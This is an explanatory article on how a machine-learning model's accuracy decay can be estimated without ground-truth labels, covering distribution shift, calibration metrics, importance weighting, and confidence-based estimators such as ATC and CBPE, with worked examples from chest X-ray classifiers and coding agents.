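# Can a model detect its own performance decay without ground-truth labels?

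## What would it mean for a model to notice that it is getting worse?

Performance decay is a decline in how well a machine-learning model does its task after it is deployed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the major problems of models in operation. Measuring it directly requires ground-truth labels, the correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. While building a model, developers hold back some of their labelled data to measure its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. Once the model is in use, new inputs often come without labels.

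Label-free accuracy estimation is the attempt to work out a model's accuracy from its inputs and behaviour. It involves both source data, the labelled examples on which developers built and tested the model, and target data, the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Any difference between the two is called a distribution shift.

Ordinary software monitoring is little help in detecting a drop in accuracy. A classifier with a 30% error rate runs as fast as one with a 10% error rate, returns outputs in the same format and triggers no error message.

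### Why the labels are missing

Some models get their labels quickly. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts tomorrow's stock prices, which can be scored tomorrow. For many other models, labels take months to arrive or never do. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which reported missing labels as an obstacle. Labels can also be lost when somebody acts on the model's output, as when a bank blocks a payment as suspected fraud and may never learn whether it was honest.

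A classifier that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal will probably perform somewhat worse when a new hospital adopts it. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that several models all did worse at separating malignant from benign masses when tested on two outside collections of images. The average loss was 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears.

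To learn how well its own copy is performing, the hospital needs radiologists to read the same images, and radiologists are scarce. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the British shortfall at 30% and the backlog at some 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. If hospitals let the software report normal images without a radiologist, which British rules do not yet allow, they would also lose the usual audits of disagreements between readers. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors the 17 of its own imaging algorithms that were then in use. Its systems log crashes automatically, but a badly placed outline of an organ is found only when a person sees it. Only three of the 17 algorithms yield human-corrected outlines that could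 serve as labels.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) raises a further difficulty in medicine, where the software's advice can change the outcome. If doctors treat a patient early because of a warning, the patient may never develop the disease that would have confirmed it.

Coding agents have the same problem for different reasons. An agent is a model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. A coding agent reads a software project, edits files, runs programs and submits a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. The label for a patch would be a verdict on whether it does what was requested and breaks nothing else. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked for such verdicts on 33,596 patches by coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded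 review for 61%. Of the rest, 59% had only AI reviewers, so about 16% of all the patches had any recorded human review, though people may read a patch without leaving a comment. The share of projects that merged every agent patch unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

Passing automated tests is an imperfect label for whether code is correct. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for a standard set of 500 programming tasks and reran 11,041 agent patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them. One task required the code to convert a password to text before handing it to another program. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Some of the 2,184 rejections may be wrong, since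 stronger tests can also reject valid solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues revised or removed new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to one particular solution, and that the count still depends on the assumptions in the revised tests.

### Where the decay comes from

Accuracy can fall because the data change, because the model or its serving software changes, or because a single session grows long. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls all of these "model drift", but they need different fixes and produce different signs.

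Changes in the data are the classic case. If a model is fixed and deterministic and the system around it works properly, Kivimäki and colleagues observe, only a change in the data can produce a lasting change in performance. (Accuracy on any one batch still wobbles by chance.) Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer and $p(x,y)$ for how often the two occur together. This joint frequency splits in two ways,

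$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y),$$

and the types of shift differ in which factor moves.

- **Covariate shift:** $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not. The new hospital has a different scanner that produces grainier X-rays. A radiologist would give any particular image the same diagnosis as before, but the classifier now meets many images unlike those it learned from.
- **Label shift:** $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ does not. The new hospital treats more pneumonia, though each pneumonia looks the way it always did. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of pneumonia cases and clears 95% of healthy patients. Where 5% of patients have pneumonia, its accuracy is 94%; where 40% have it, accuracy is 85%, although the classifier is no worse on either group.
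- **Concept shift:** $p(y\mid x)$ changes. Nash and colleagues note that radiology has no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray, and that some researchers exclude harmless chronic changes which others might accept. If a hospital adopts the stricter definition, the correct answer for an X-ray with old scarring goes from normal to abnormal without a pixel changing.

In practice, moving a model between hospitals can cause all of these at once. Concept shift is the hardest to detect without labels, because the inputs may look the same as before, and some decay of this kind provably leaves no trace in unlabelled data. A model can also stay confident in answers that have become wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that performance estimates based on confidence then tend to be too high.

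The assumption of a fixed model fails for much of today's AI, which people use over the internet while the provider keeps adjusting it. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. At first, neither staff use nor internal evaluations reproduced the problems. An earlier episode, in August and September 2025, came from three infrastructure bugs. It also looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Neither episode was caused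 by a change in the inputs, so a test that compares this month's inputs with last month's would have had nothing to detect.

Performance can also decay within a single session. A language model works from its context, the text of the conversation so far, which grows with every question, answer and tool result until it approaches the model's limit. Detecting this decay means comparing the fifth step with the two-hundredth on the same afternoon. Different causes can also produce the same symptoms. Anthropic's deletion bug began only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and from then on the agent became forgetful and repetitive, which a user could easily have blamed on the length of the conversation.

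### An average, an alarm and a single answer

"Noticing" decay can mean estimating accuracy over a batch, raising an alarm when accuracy falls, or identifying which individual answers are wrong. A hospital deciding whether to keep a classifier wants the estimate, while the engineers who run it want the alarm. A programmer who has time to read only five of forty patches wants to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. A method that does one of these well may do another badly, but people often cite evidence for one as though it applied to the others.

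Most methods start from confidence, a number meant to reflect how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose three hypothetical models answer the same ten questions. Each gets the first seven right and the last three wrong, so each is 70% accurate. They differ only in the confidence they assign to their answers.

| Answer | Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
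| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 7 | right | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| **Average confidence** | | **0.70** | **0.96** | **0.70** |
| **ECE** | | **0** | **0.26** | **0.30** |
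| **AUROC** | | **0.50** | **1.00** | **0.38** |

Model A's average confidence matches its accuracy, but every answer has the same confidence score, so the scores can't help find errors. Model B's average confidence overstates its accuracy by 26 points, but its three least confident answers are its three mistakes.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of right answers at each level: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. In symbols, with $S$ for the confidence and $C=1$ for a correct answer, perfect calibration means $P(C=1\mid S=s)=s$ for every level $s$. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. One sorts the $n$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

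$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|A_m-C_m\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $A_m$ their accuracy and $C_m$ their average confidence. Zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins; the table uses bins a tenth wide.

A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when the model is poorly calibrated. Model C gets three of its five answers at 0.90 confidence right, and four of its five at 0.50. It is overconfident by 30 points in the first group and underconfident by 30 points in the second, so the two gaps cancel in the average.

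The AUROC measures ranking separately. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Model B orders all 21 correctly and scores 1.0. Model A ties on every pair and scores 0.5. Model C scores 8 out of 21, or about 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

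Calibration also depends on both the model and the data. If the questions get harder and Model A answers only four in ten correctly but still assigns every answer a confidence of 0.70, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 even though its confidence scores haven't changed.

An alarm's false-alarm rate is how often it goes off when accuracy has not fallen, and its detection delay is the time between the start of a fall and the alarm. Reducing one usually increases the other. Factories have long used control charts, which Kivimäki and colleagues describe, and a common rule is to raise an alarm when a measurement strays three standard deviations from its normal level. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% and someone can score it in batches of 100. The standard deviation is then 3 points, so the alarm goes off below 81%, which happens by chance in about one batch in 500. If true accuracy drops to 85%,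 only about one batch in ten falls below that threshold, so the average wait is about ten batches. Raising the threshold to 84% cuts the wait to about three batches but increases false alarms to one batch in 50. These figures assume that the batches are labeled, whereas a label-free monitor has to estimate the number of errors, which adds estimation error.

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 20 independent batches. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared several schemes on models whose accuracy stayed constant. Schemes that accumulate small deviations over time stayed near the intended 5%, while repeated testing without a correction far exceeded it.

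It is hard to say how long real delays last. Anthropic's three changes stayed in place for 34, 15 and 4 days before the company reversed or repaired them, so detection took at most that long. User complaints prompted the investigation. Bajaj classified 36 verifiable public incidents and judged 53% of them silent, meaning they surfaced only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check, typically weeks or months later. However, incidents that reach courts and the press are not a random sample.

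Many monitors react to a change in the data, but Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) stress in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that such a change does not show that performance has fallen. A shift is harmful if it lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance.

### Whose signal, and who reads it

In this question, "its own" refers to the signals a model produces: the probabilities behind its answer, the confidence it states in words, the spread of its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, or the numerical activity inside the network. The model itself may use these signals, or an outside program may collect them, and the model does not need to be self-aware in either case.

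Assessing a batch of answers or raising an alarm nearly always requires a program outside the model. An image classifier handles one X-ray at a time and keeps no record of last month's, so it can't compare today's confidence with last month's. An outside program is less necessary for telling whether a single answer is wrong, because the relevant signal comes with the answer. A language model can output a confidence level when prompted, and an agent in a long session has at least some of its earlier steps in its context. An agent can therefore act alone when its confidence is high and hand over to a person when it is low, an arrangement known as a confidence gate.

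Kivimäki and colleagues divide monitoring methods into those that observe the input data, the model's inner workings or its outputs. Tests of the inputs alone don't use the model's own signals. They can show that the new hospital's X-rays are grainier, but not whether this classifier copes with the grain, because some classifiers handle it better than others.

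## Can accuracy be known at all without labels?

Unlabelled data alone can't determine a model's accuracy. Estimating it also requires an assumption about how the target data differ from the source data, and different assumptions can give different estimates from the same data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers.

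### Two hospitals with the same images

Suppose two hospitals receive the same 1,000 chest X-rays. A hundred of the images show old, harmless scarring, and the classifier calls all hundred normal. One hospital counts old scarring as normal, and the classifier gets 900 images right there. The other counts it as abnormal, which makes those hundred answers wrong, so the classifier gets only 800 right.

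The images are identical at both hospitals, so the classifier's outputs, its confidence, its internal activity and anything else a monitor could compute from the images are identical too. Any label-free method must therefore give both hospitals the same estimate. An estimate of 90% is correct at the lenient hospital and 10 points too high at the strict one. An estimate of 85% is 5 points off at both, and no method can guarantee a smaller error.

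The general proof by Garg and colleagues assumes that the estimator knows exactly $p_s(x,y)$, the source data with labels, and $p_t(x)$, the target inputs, which is more than it could know in practice. It lacks only $p_t(y\mid x)$, the correct answers for those inputs. They show that the estimator can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions leave a single possible $p_t(y\mid x)$.

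One direction is simple. If only one $p_t(y\mid x)$ is possible, it gives the probability that each of the classifier's answers is wrong, and averaging over the target inputs gives the error rate. For the other direction, suppose that two candidates, $p$ and $p'$, both remain possible for a yes-or-no question. Build a classifier that answers "no" wherever $p$ gives "yes" a higher probability than $p'$ does, and "yes" wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. Each of these answers is more likely to be wrong under $p$, so the classifier's error rate is higher under $p$ by

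$$\sum_x p_t(x)\,\bigl|\,p(\text{yes}\mid x)-p'(\text{yes}\mid x)\,\bigr| > 0.$$

The classifier has two possible error rates, and everything observable is the same in both cases.

The words "any classifier whatsoever" matter because the accuracy of some classifiers can be known without labels. For example, a program that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin is right about half the time, whatever the correct answers are. But a method meant for classifiers in general can't assume that the classifier has this property.

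Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, since the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers that return a set of plausible answers. The limit also applies to methods that work well in practice. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their own such method, average thresholded confidence, must fail on some shifts. Error bounds based on disagreement between models need assumptions too.

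### One firing rate, two accuracies

The same problem arises even when the shift is known to be either a label shift or a covariate shift. Suppose half of the source cases are positive. A medical test flags 90% of positives and 30% of negatives, and the model repeats the test's result. The model is right on 90% of positives and 70% of negatives, so its accuracy on source cases is 80%. The test flags 60% of source cases, but 78% of cases once the model is in use.

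Under label shift, the test still fires on 90% of positives and 30% of negatives, so the extra firing must come from extra positives. Under covariate shift, what stays fixed is the meaning of a result: 75% of cases where the test fires are positive, and 87.5% of cases where it stays silent are negative. Per 1,000 cases, the two assumptions give:

| | Source | Target, label shift | Target, covariate shift |
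|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, positive | 450 | 720 | 585 |
| Fires, negative | 150 | 60 | 195 |
| Silent, positive | 50 | 80 | 27.5 |
| Silent, negative | 350 | 140 | 192.5 |
| **Test fires** | **600** | **780** | **780** |
| **Model correct** | **800** | **860** | **777.5** |

Accuracy has either risen to 86% or fallen to about 78%, and the unlabelled data are the same in both cases. The model's own confidence can't be used to tell which has happened. If the model is calibrated on the source data, it is 75% confident when the test fires and 87.5% confident when the test doesn't. Its average confidence on the target data is then 77.75% whether accuracy rose or fell, which is correct only under covariate shift.

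The two assumptions can give the same accuracy. If the test fired on 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, accuracy would be 80% under both, whatever the firing rate. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong because of a sign error in their derivation. The rates are equal when the two classes are equally common in the source data and the classifier splits them at the midpoint. Their general result doesn't depend on this example.

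### Importance weighting

Importance weighting turns either assumption into an estimate. It reuses the labelled source examples but counts some more heavily than others, so that the weighted collection resembles the target data. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer, its error rate on the target data is

$$\text{Error}_t=\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(x,y)}{p_s(x,y)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over source examples and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The fraction is the weight. It contains the unknown $p_t(x,y)$, but each assumption simplifies it.

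**Under covariate shift**, $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels, leaving $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$. In the example, cases where the test fires get a weight of $0.78/0.60=1.3$, and cases where it doesn't get $0.22/0.40=0.55$. False alarms make up 15% of source cases and missed positives 5%, so the estimated error is $1.3\times0.15+0.55\times0.05=0.2225$.

**Under label shift**, $p(x\mid y)$ cancels and the weight is $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. We don't observe $p_t(y)$, but *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) recovers it using the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. If a share $\pi$ of target cases is positive, the test fires on a share $0.9\pi+0.3(1-\pi)$ of all target cases. Setting this equal to the observed rate of 0.78 gives $\pi=0.8$. Positives then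 get a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and negatives $0.2/0.5=0.4$, so the estimated error is $1.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.15=0.14$.

With more classes, the single equation becomes a system of linear equations, which has a unique solution only if the model's outputs distinguish the classes. A test that fired equally often on positives and negatives would have the same firing rate for every $\pi$. The source data must also include every class that occurs in the target data. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses label-shift weights to estimate a model's calibration error on unlabelled target data.

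Another method also relies on the covariate-shift assumption but uses no weights. It estimates the model's expected error for each kind of input, then averages those estimates over the target inputs. Under further assumptions, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this method to source data in which some labels are missing for a reason, such as the labels of payments that a bank blocked.

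### Inputs that the source data lack

Importance weighting fails when target inputs lie outside the source data. Suppose the classifier's developers tested it only on adults, and 10% of the new hospital's patients are children. For the children's X-rays $p_s(x)=0$, so the weight is undefined and there are no labelled examples to reweight. Even if covariate shift holds perfectly, a classifier that is 90% accurate on the adults could have an overall accuracy anywhere from 81%, if it gets every child wrong, to 91%, if it gets every child right. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves a version of this with two worlds that differ only in the labels of inputs missing from the source data.

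In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied training a model for new data. They proved that assuming covariate shift does not guarantee success, even when some available classifier would do well on both source and target data. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical without target labels, where reweighting the training examples greatly helps on one task and severely hurts on the other.

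Inputs that are merely rare in the source data cause trouble too. If a type of image makes up 0.1% of the source data and 10% of the target data, its weight is 100. Among 5,000 labelled source images there would be about five of this type, and each would move the accuracy estimate by 2 percentage points. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) limits such weights by mixing some of the target distribution into the denominator:

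$$w_\alpha=\frac{p_t}{\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)p_s}.$$

This weight cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weight of 100 falls to about 9. The estimate becomes steadier, but it gives the unusual images too little influence.

The ratio is hard to estimate for data as complex as images. *Mandoline* (2021) has users name the properties along which they expect the data to shift, and weights the examples by those properties. This makes estimation easier, but only if users name the right properties. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trains models for cases where the target data extend beyond the source data, but it needs labeled validation data from the region the source data don't cover.

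### When inputs and answers both shift

A new hospital may have both a grainier scanner and more pneumonia, in which case neither assumption holds. Accuracy can still be estimated if the joint change is limited enough.

One such limit is that the frequency of each answer changes separately within known groups, such as age groups, while everything else stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that the error rate is then

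$$\text{Error}_t=\sum_a p_t(a)\,\bigl[\pi_a m_a+(1-\pi_a)\,r_a\bigr],$$

where $p_t(a)$ is the share of target cases in group $a$, $\pi_a$ is the share of positives in that group, $m_a$ is the share of positives that the model misses and $r_a$ is its false-alarm rate on negatives. The last two come from the source data. This amounts to doing the label-shift calculation once per group.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes a "sparse joint shift", in which the labels and a few features change together, while the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. Nobody has to know in advance which features shifted. The paper's method, SEES, reweights the source data so that its inputs match the target inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. In theory, this identifies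 the shift if the remaining features distinguish the labels well enough. That condition can fail once more than half of the features are free to shift.

Chen and colleagues tried this on records of Covid-19 tests. They raised the share of positives from 40% in both age groups to 80% among older people and 50% among younger ones. The classifier's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated 16.7 points, Lipton and colleagues' label-shift method 26.3 and a covariate-shift method 1.6. The simulated shift was exactly the kind SEES assumes, so this test favoured SEES. On real differences between American states and between years, the typical error of the two versions of SEES ranged from 1.7 to 3.0 points, against 2.1 to 5.2 for the other methods. One version of SEES did slightly worse than the label-shift method on insurance data. In simulations, errors often grew as more features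 shifted.

Other limits are too loose to be useful alone. In a "factorizable" joint shift, the weight is a product $u(x)\,v(y)$ of one factor for the input and one for the answer. This includes covariate shift, where $v$ is constant, and label shift, where $u$ is constant. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) showed that unlabelled data don't fully determine such a shift. In the medical test example, assuming only that the shift is factorizable would allow any accuracy from just above 22% to about 86%.

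### Choosing an assumption

Label-free estimates can still be useful, because people often know something about how their data arise. Diseases cause symptoms, so a winter outbreak changes how many patients have pneumonia but probably not what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. Lipton and colleagues use this argument to justify assuming label shift in medical diagnosis. Covariate shift would be a poor assumption there, since a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an outbreak. Tasche recommends assuming covariate shift where the inputs cause the answer, as when a borrower's income affects whether they repay a loan.

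The plausibility of covariate shift also depends on what the inputs include. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used labels to examine 169 pairs of source and target data from census and traffic tables, all with accuracy drops of more than 8 points. In at least 80% of the pairs, accuracy fell mainly because the correct answers for given inputs had changed. They expect this to be less common with images, which people usually label by looking at the image itself.

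Missing information explains some of these changes. A model that predicted income from Californian census records lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a feature recording how well people spoke English, the loss shrank to 2.1 points.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If the medical test fired on 95% of cases, label shift alone couldn't explain it, because the test fires on only 90% of positives. But a firing rate of 78% fits both label shift and covariate shift, and covariate shift fits any firing rate.

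Estimating accuracy from a wrong assumption about what has changed can be worse than assuming that nothing has. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. A drop in recorded activity could mean that people are listening less, or that the software has failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations caught with the share of warnings that are correct. When users really were less active, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average, while assuming no change was off by 0.12. When the matching had failed, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change by 0.09. Leest and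 colleagues therefore propose recording failures in the software that prepares the data, so that engineers can tell which has happened.

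## How well does a model's confidence predict its accuracy on new data?

Confidence-based methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from its confidence in its predictions. On standard image tests, the estimates are typically off by 2 to 15 percentage points, and in the worst cases by 30 or more. They are usually too high, because classifiers tend to be overconfident on data that differs from their training data.

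Most of these methods assume that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on the target data as on the source data, without modelling how the data have changed. Confirming this assumption requires labels for the target data.

### Average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC

A classifier computes a raw score $z_j$ for each class $j$. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

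$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence, $q=\max_j p_j$.

**Average confidence** (AC) uses the mean confidence on the target data as the accuracy estimate:

$$\hat A_{\text{AC}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n q_i.$$

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that if the classifier is calibrated on the target data, this estimate is right on average and converges to the true accuracy as the batch grows. They also derive confidence intervals, which account for chance but not for faulty calibration.

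Neural networks are often overconfident even on source data, so developers usually recalibrate them first. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled source data. For example, if two classes have raw scores of 4 and 1, the model's confidence in the first class is 95%. With $T=2$ it falls to 82%, but the predicted class stays the same.

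**Difference of confidences** (DoC) starts from the accuracy on source data, $A_s$, and subtracts any fall in average confidence:

$$\hat A_{\text{DoC}}=A_s-(\bar q_s-\bar q_t),$$

where $\bar q_s$ and $\bar q_t$ are the average confidence on source and target data. This corrects for overconfidence that is the same on both, but assumes that each point of lost confidence means one point of lost accuracy.

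**Average thresholded confidence** (ATC) counts confident answers. It finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of source answers below it equals the error rate on source data. The estimate is then the share of target answers at or above the threshold:

$$\frac1{n_s}\sum_i\mathbf 1[q_i^s<t]=1-A_s,\qquad \hat A_{\text{ATC}}=\frac1{n_t}\sum_i\mathbf 1[q_i^t\ge t].$$

The table shows the results of the three methods on hypothetical chest X-rays, ten from the source data and ten from each of two new scanners. One scanner produces grainy images, which lower the classifier's confidence. The other produces faint images that hide the shadows of pneumonia. The classifier labels all ten faint images normal, although five of the patients have pneumonia.

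| Image | Source | Grainy | Faint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| **True accuracy** | **80%** | **60%** | **50%** |
| **AC estimate** | | **78.9%** | **92.3%** |
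| **DoC estimate** | | **73.5%** | **86.9%** |
| **ATC estimate** | | **60%** | **90%** |

Accuracy on the source images is 80%, so ATC sets its threshold so that two of the ten source scores fall below it. Any value between 0.66 and 0.80 works, and this example uses 0.75. Four of the ten grainy images score below 0.75, so ATC estimates 60% accuracy, which is correct. Only one faint image scores below 0.75, so ATC estimates 90%, but the true accuracy is 50%. All three methods estimate that accuracy has risen on the faint images, because the classifier has high confidence in its wrong predictions.

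ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, beat the other methods in every group of tests they ran. Twelve of these groups covered altered or newly collected photographs, satellite images, cell images, product reviews, online comments and handwritten digits. After temperature scaling, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the group, compared with 2.4 to 14.8 for estimates based on average confidence.

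ATC and average confidence both did much worse on four tests where familiar classes contained new types of object, as when a classifier that learned "dog" from some breeds meets others. ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 10 to 20 points on these tests, and those from average confidence by 22 to 30. Temperature scaling had also helped less. It cut the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 points on newly collected versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but only from 41.7 to 29.9 on the hardest of the four tests.

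### Why classifiers become overconfident

A classifier can lose its calibration even under pure covariate shift. Suppose it gives a group of X-rays an 80% chance of showing pneumonia. Half come from patients with an enlarged heart and half from other patients. Pneumonia is present in 70% of the first half and 90% of the second, so 80% is correct for the group as a whole. At a new hospital, nine in ten of the X-rays given this score come from patients with an enlarged heart. The share with pneumonia falls to 72%, but the classifier still reports 80%.

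The same classifier would be underconfident at a hospital with fewer heart patients. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) compared estimated with true error rates in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* and found that overconfidence is far more common in practice.

One reason a classifier can be confident but wrong on new data is that it relies on shortcuts, which are clues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. For example, one hospital might print a mark on the X-rays of very ill patients. If the mark means something else at another hospital, a classifier that relies on it may give wrong answers there with high confidence.

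Garg and colleagues used an artificial task of this kind to show when ATC works. Suppose, for example, that a classifier adds up points for and against each answer. The real evidence contributes between 1 and 9 points towards the correct answer, with every value equally likely. A shortcut contributes 3 points, usually towards the correct answer but sometimes towards the wrong one. The classifier errs only when the shortcut favours the wrong answer and the real evidence contributes less than 3 points, which happens in a quarter of the cases where the shortcut favours the wrong answer.

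If the shortcut misleads in 20% of source cases, the error rate is 5%. ATC then sets its threshold at a margin of 1 point between the two answers. The cases below the threshold are the misleading ones with evidence worth 2 to 4 points, and they are a quarter of all misleading cases, as are the errors. If the shortcut misleads in 80% of target cases, both the error rate and the share of cases below the threshold rise to 20%, so the estimate is correct. But half of the answers below the threshold are correct, and half of the errors lie above it. ATC can therefore estimate a batch's accuracy correctly while doing poorly at identifying which answers are wrong.

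The estimate fails if the real evidence also becomes weaker. If that evidence is worth only 1 to 3.5 points in the target data, the classifier is wrong in 80% of the misleading cases, but its confidence falls below the threshold in only 60% of the misleading cases. ATC therefore estimates an accuracy of 52%, when the true accuracy is 36%.

### Recalibrating for the target data

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends average confidence to other measures of performance. For a yes-or-no classifier, it first converts each score into a calibrated probability that the correct answer is "yes". Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 X-rays as pneumonia, with an average probability of 80%, and clears the other 900, with an average probability of 2%. The expected result is 80 correct warnings, 20 false alarms, 18 missed cases and 882 correctly cleared patients. The estimated accuracy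 is 96.2%, but the classifier catches only an estimated 80 of 98 pneumonia cases (82%).

In general, if $c(x_i)$ is the calibrated probability of "yes" and $m(\hat y,y)$ is the value of a performance measure when the model answers $\hat y$ and the truth is $y$, the estimate is

$$\hat m=\frac1n\sum_i\bigl[c(x_i)\,m(\hat y_i,1)+(1-c(x_i))\,m(\hat y_i,0)\bigr].$$

For accuracy, $m$ is 1 when the answer matches the truth and 0 otherwise.

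Białek, Kuberski and Perrakis (2024), in *We Don't Need No Labels*, adapt this method to covariate shift. Their version, M-CBPE, works in four steps:

1. Train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Let $r(x)$ be its estimate of the probability that an input $x$ comes from the target data.
2. Give each source example the weight $w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{r(x)}{1-r(x)}$, which is high for inputs that are more common in the target data.
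3. Recalibrate the monitored model on the weighted source examples.
4. Apply the new calibration to the target data and calculate the CBPE estimate.

In the enlarged-heart example, images with an enlarged heart would get a weight of 1.8 and the others 0.2. The recalibrated probability is then $(1.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.9)/2=0.72$, which is correct at the new hospital.

The accuracy estimate's error can't exceed the calibration error that remains on the target data, but measuring that calibration error requires labels. Like importance weighting, M-CBPE fails under concept shift or when too few source examples resemble the target inputs.

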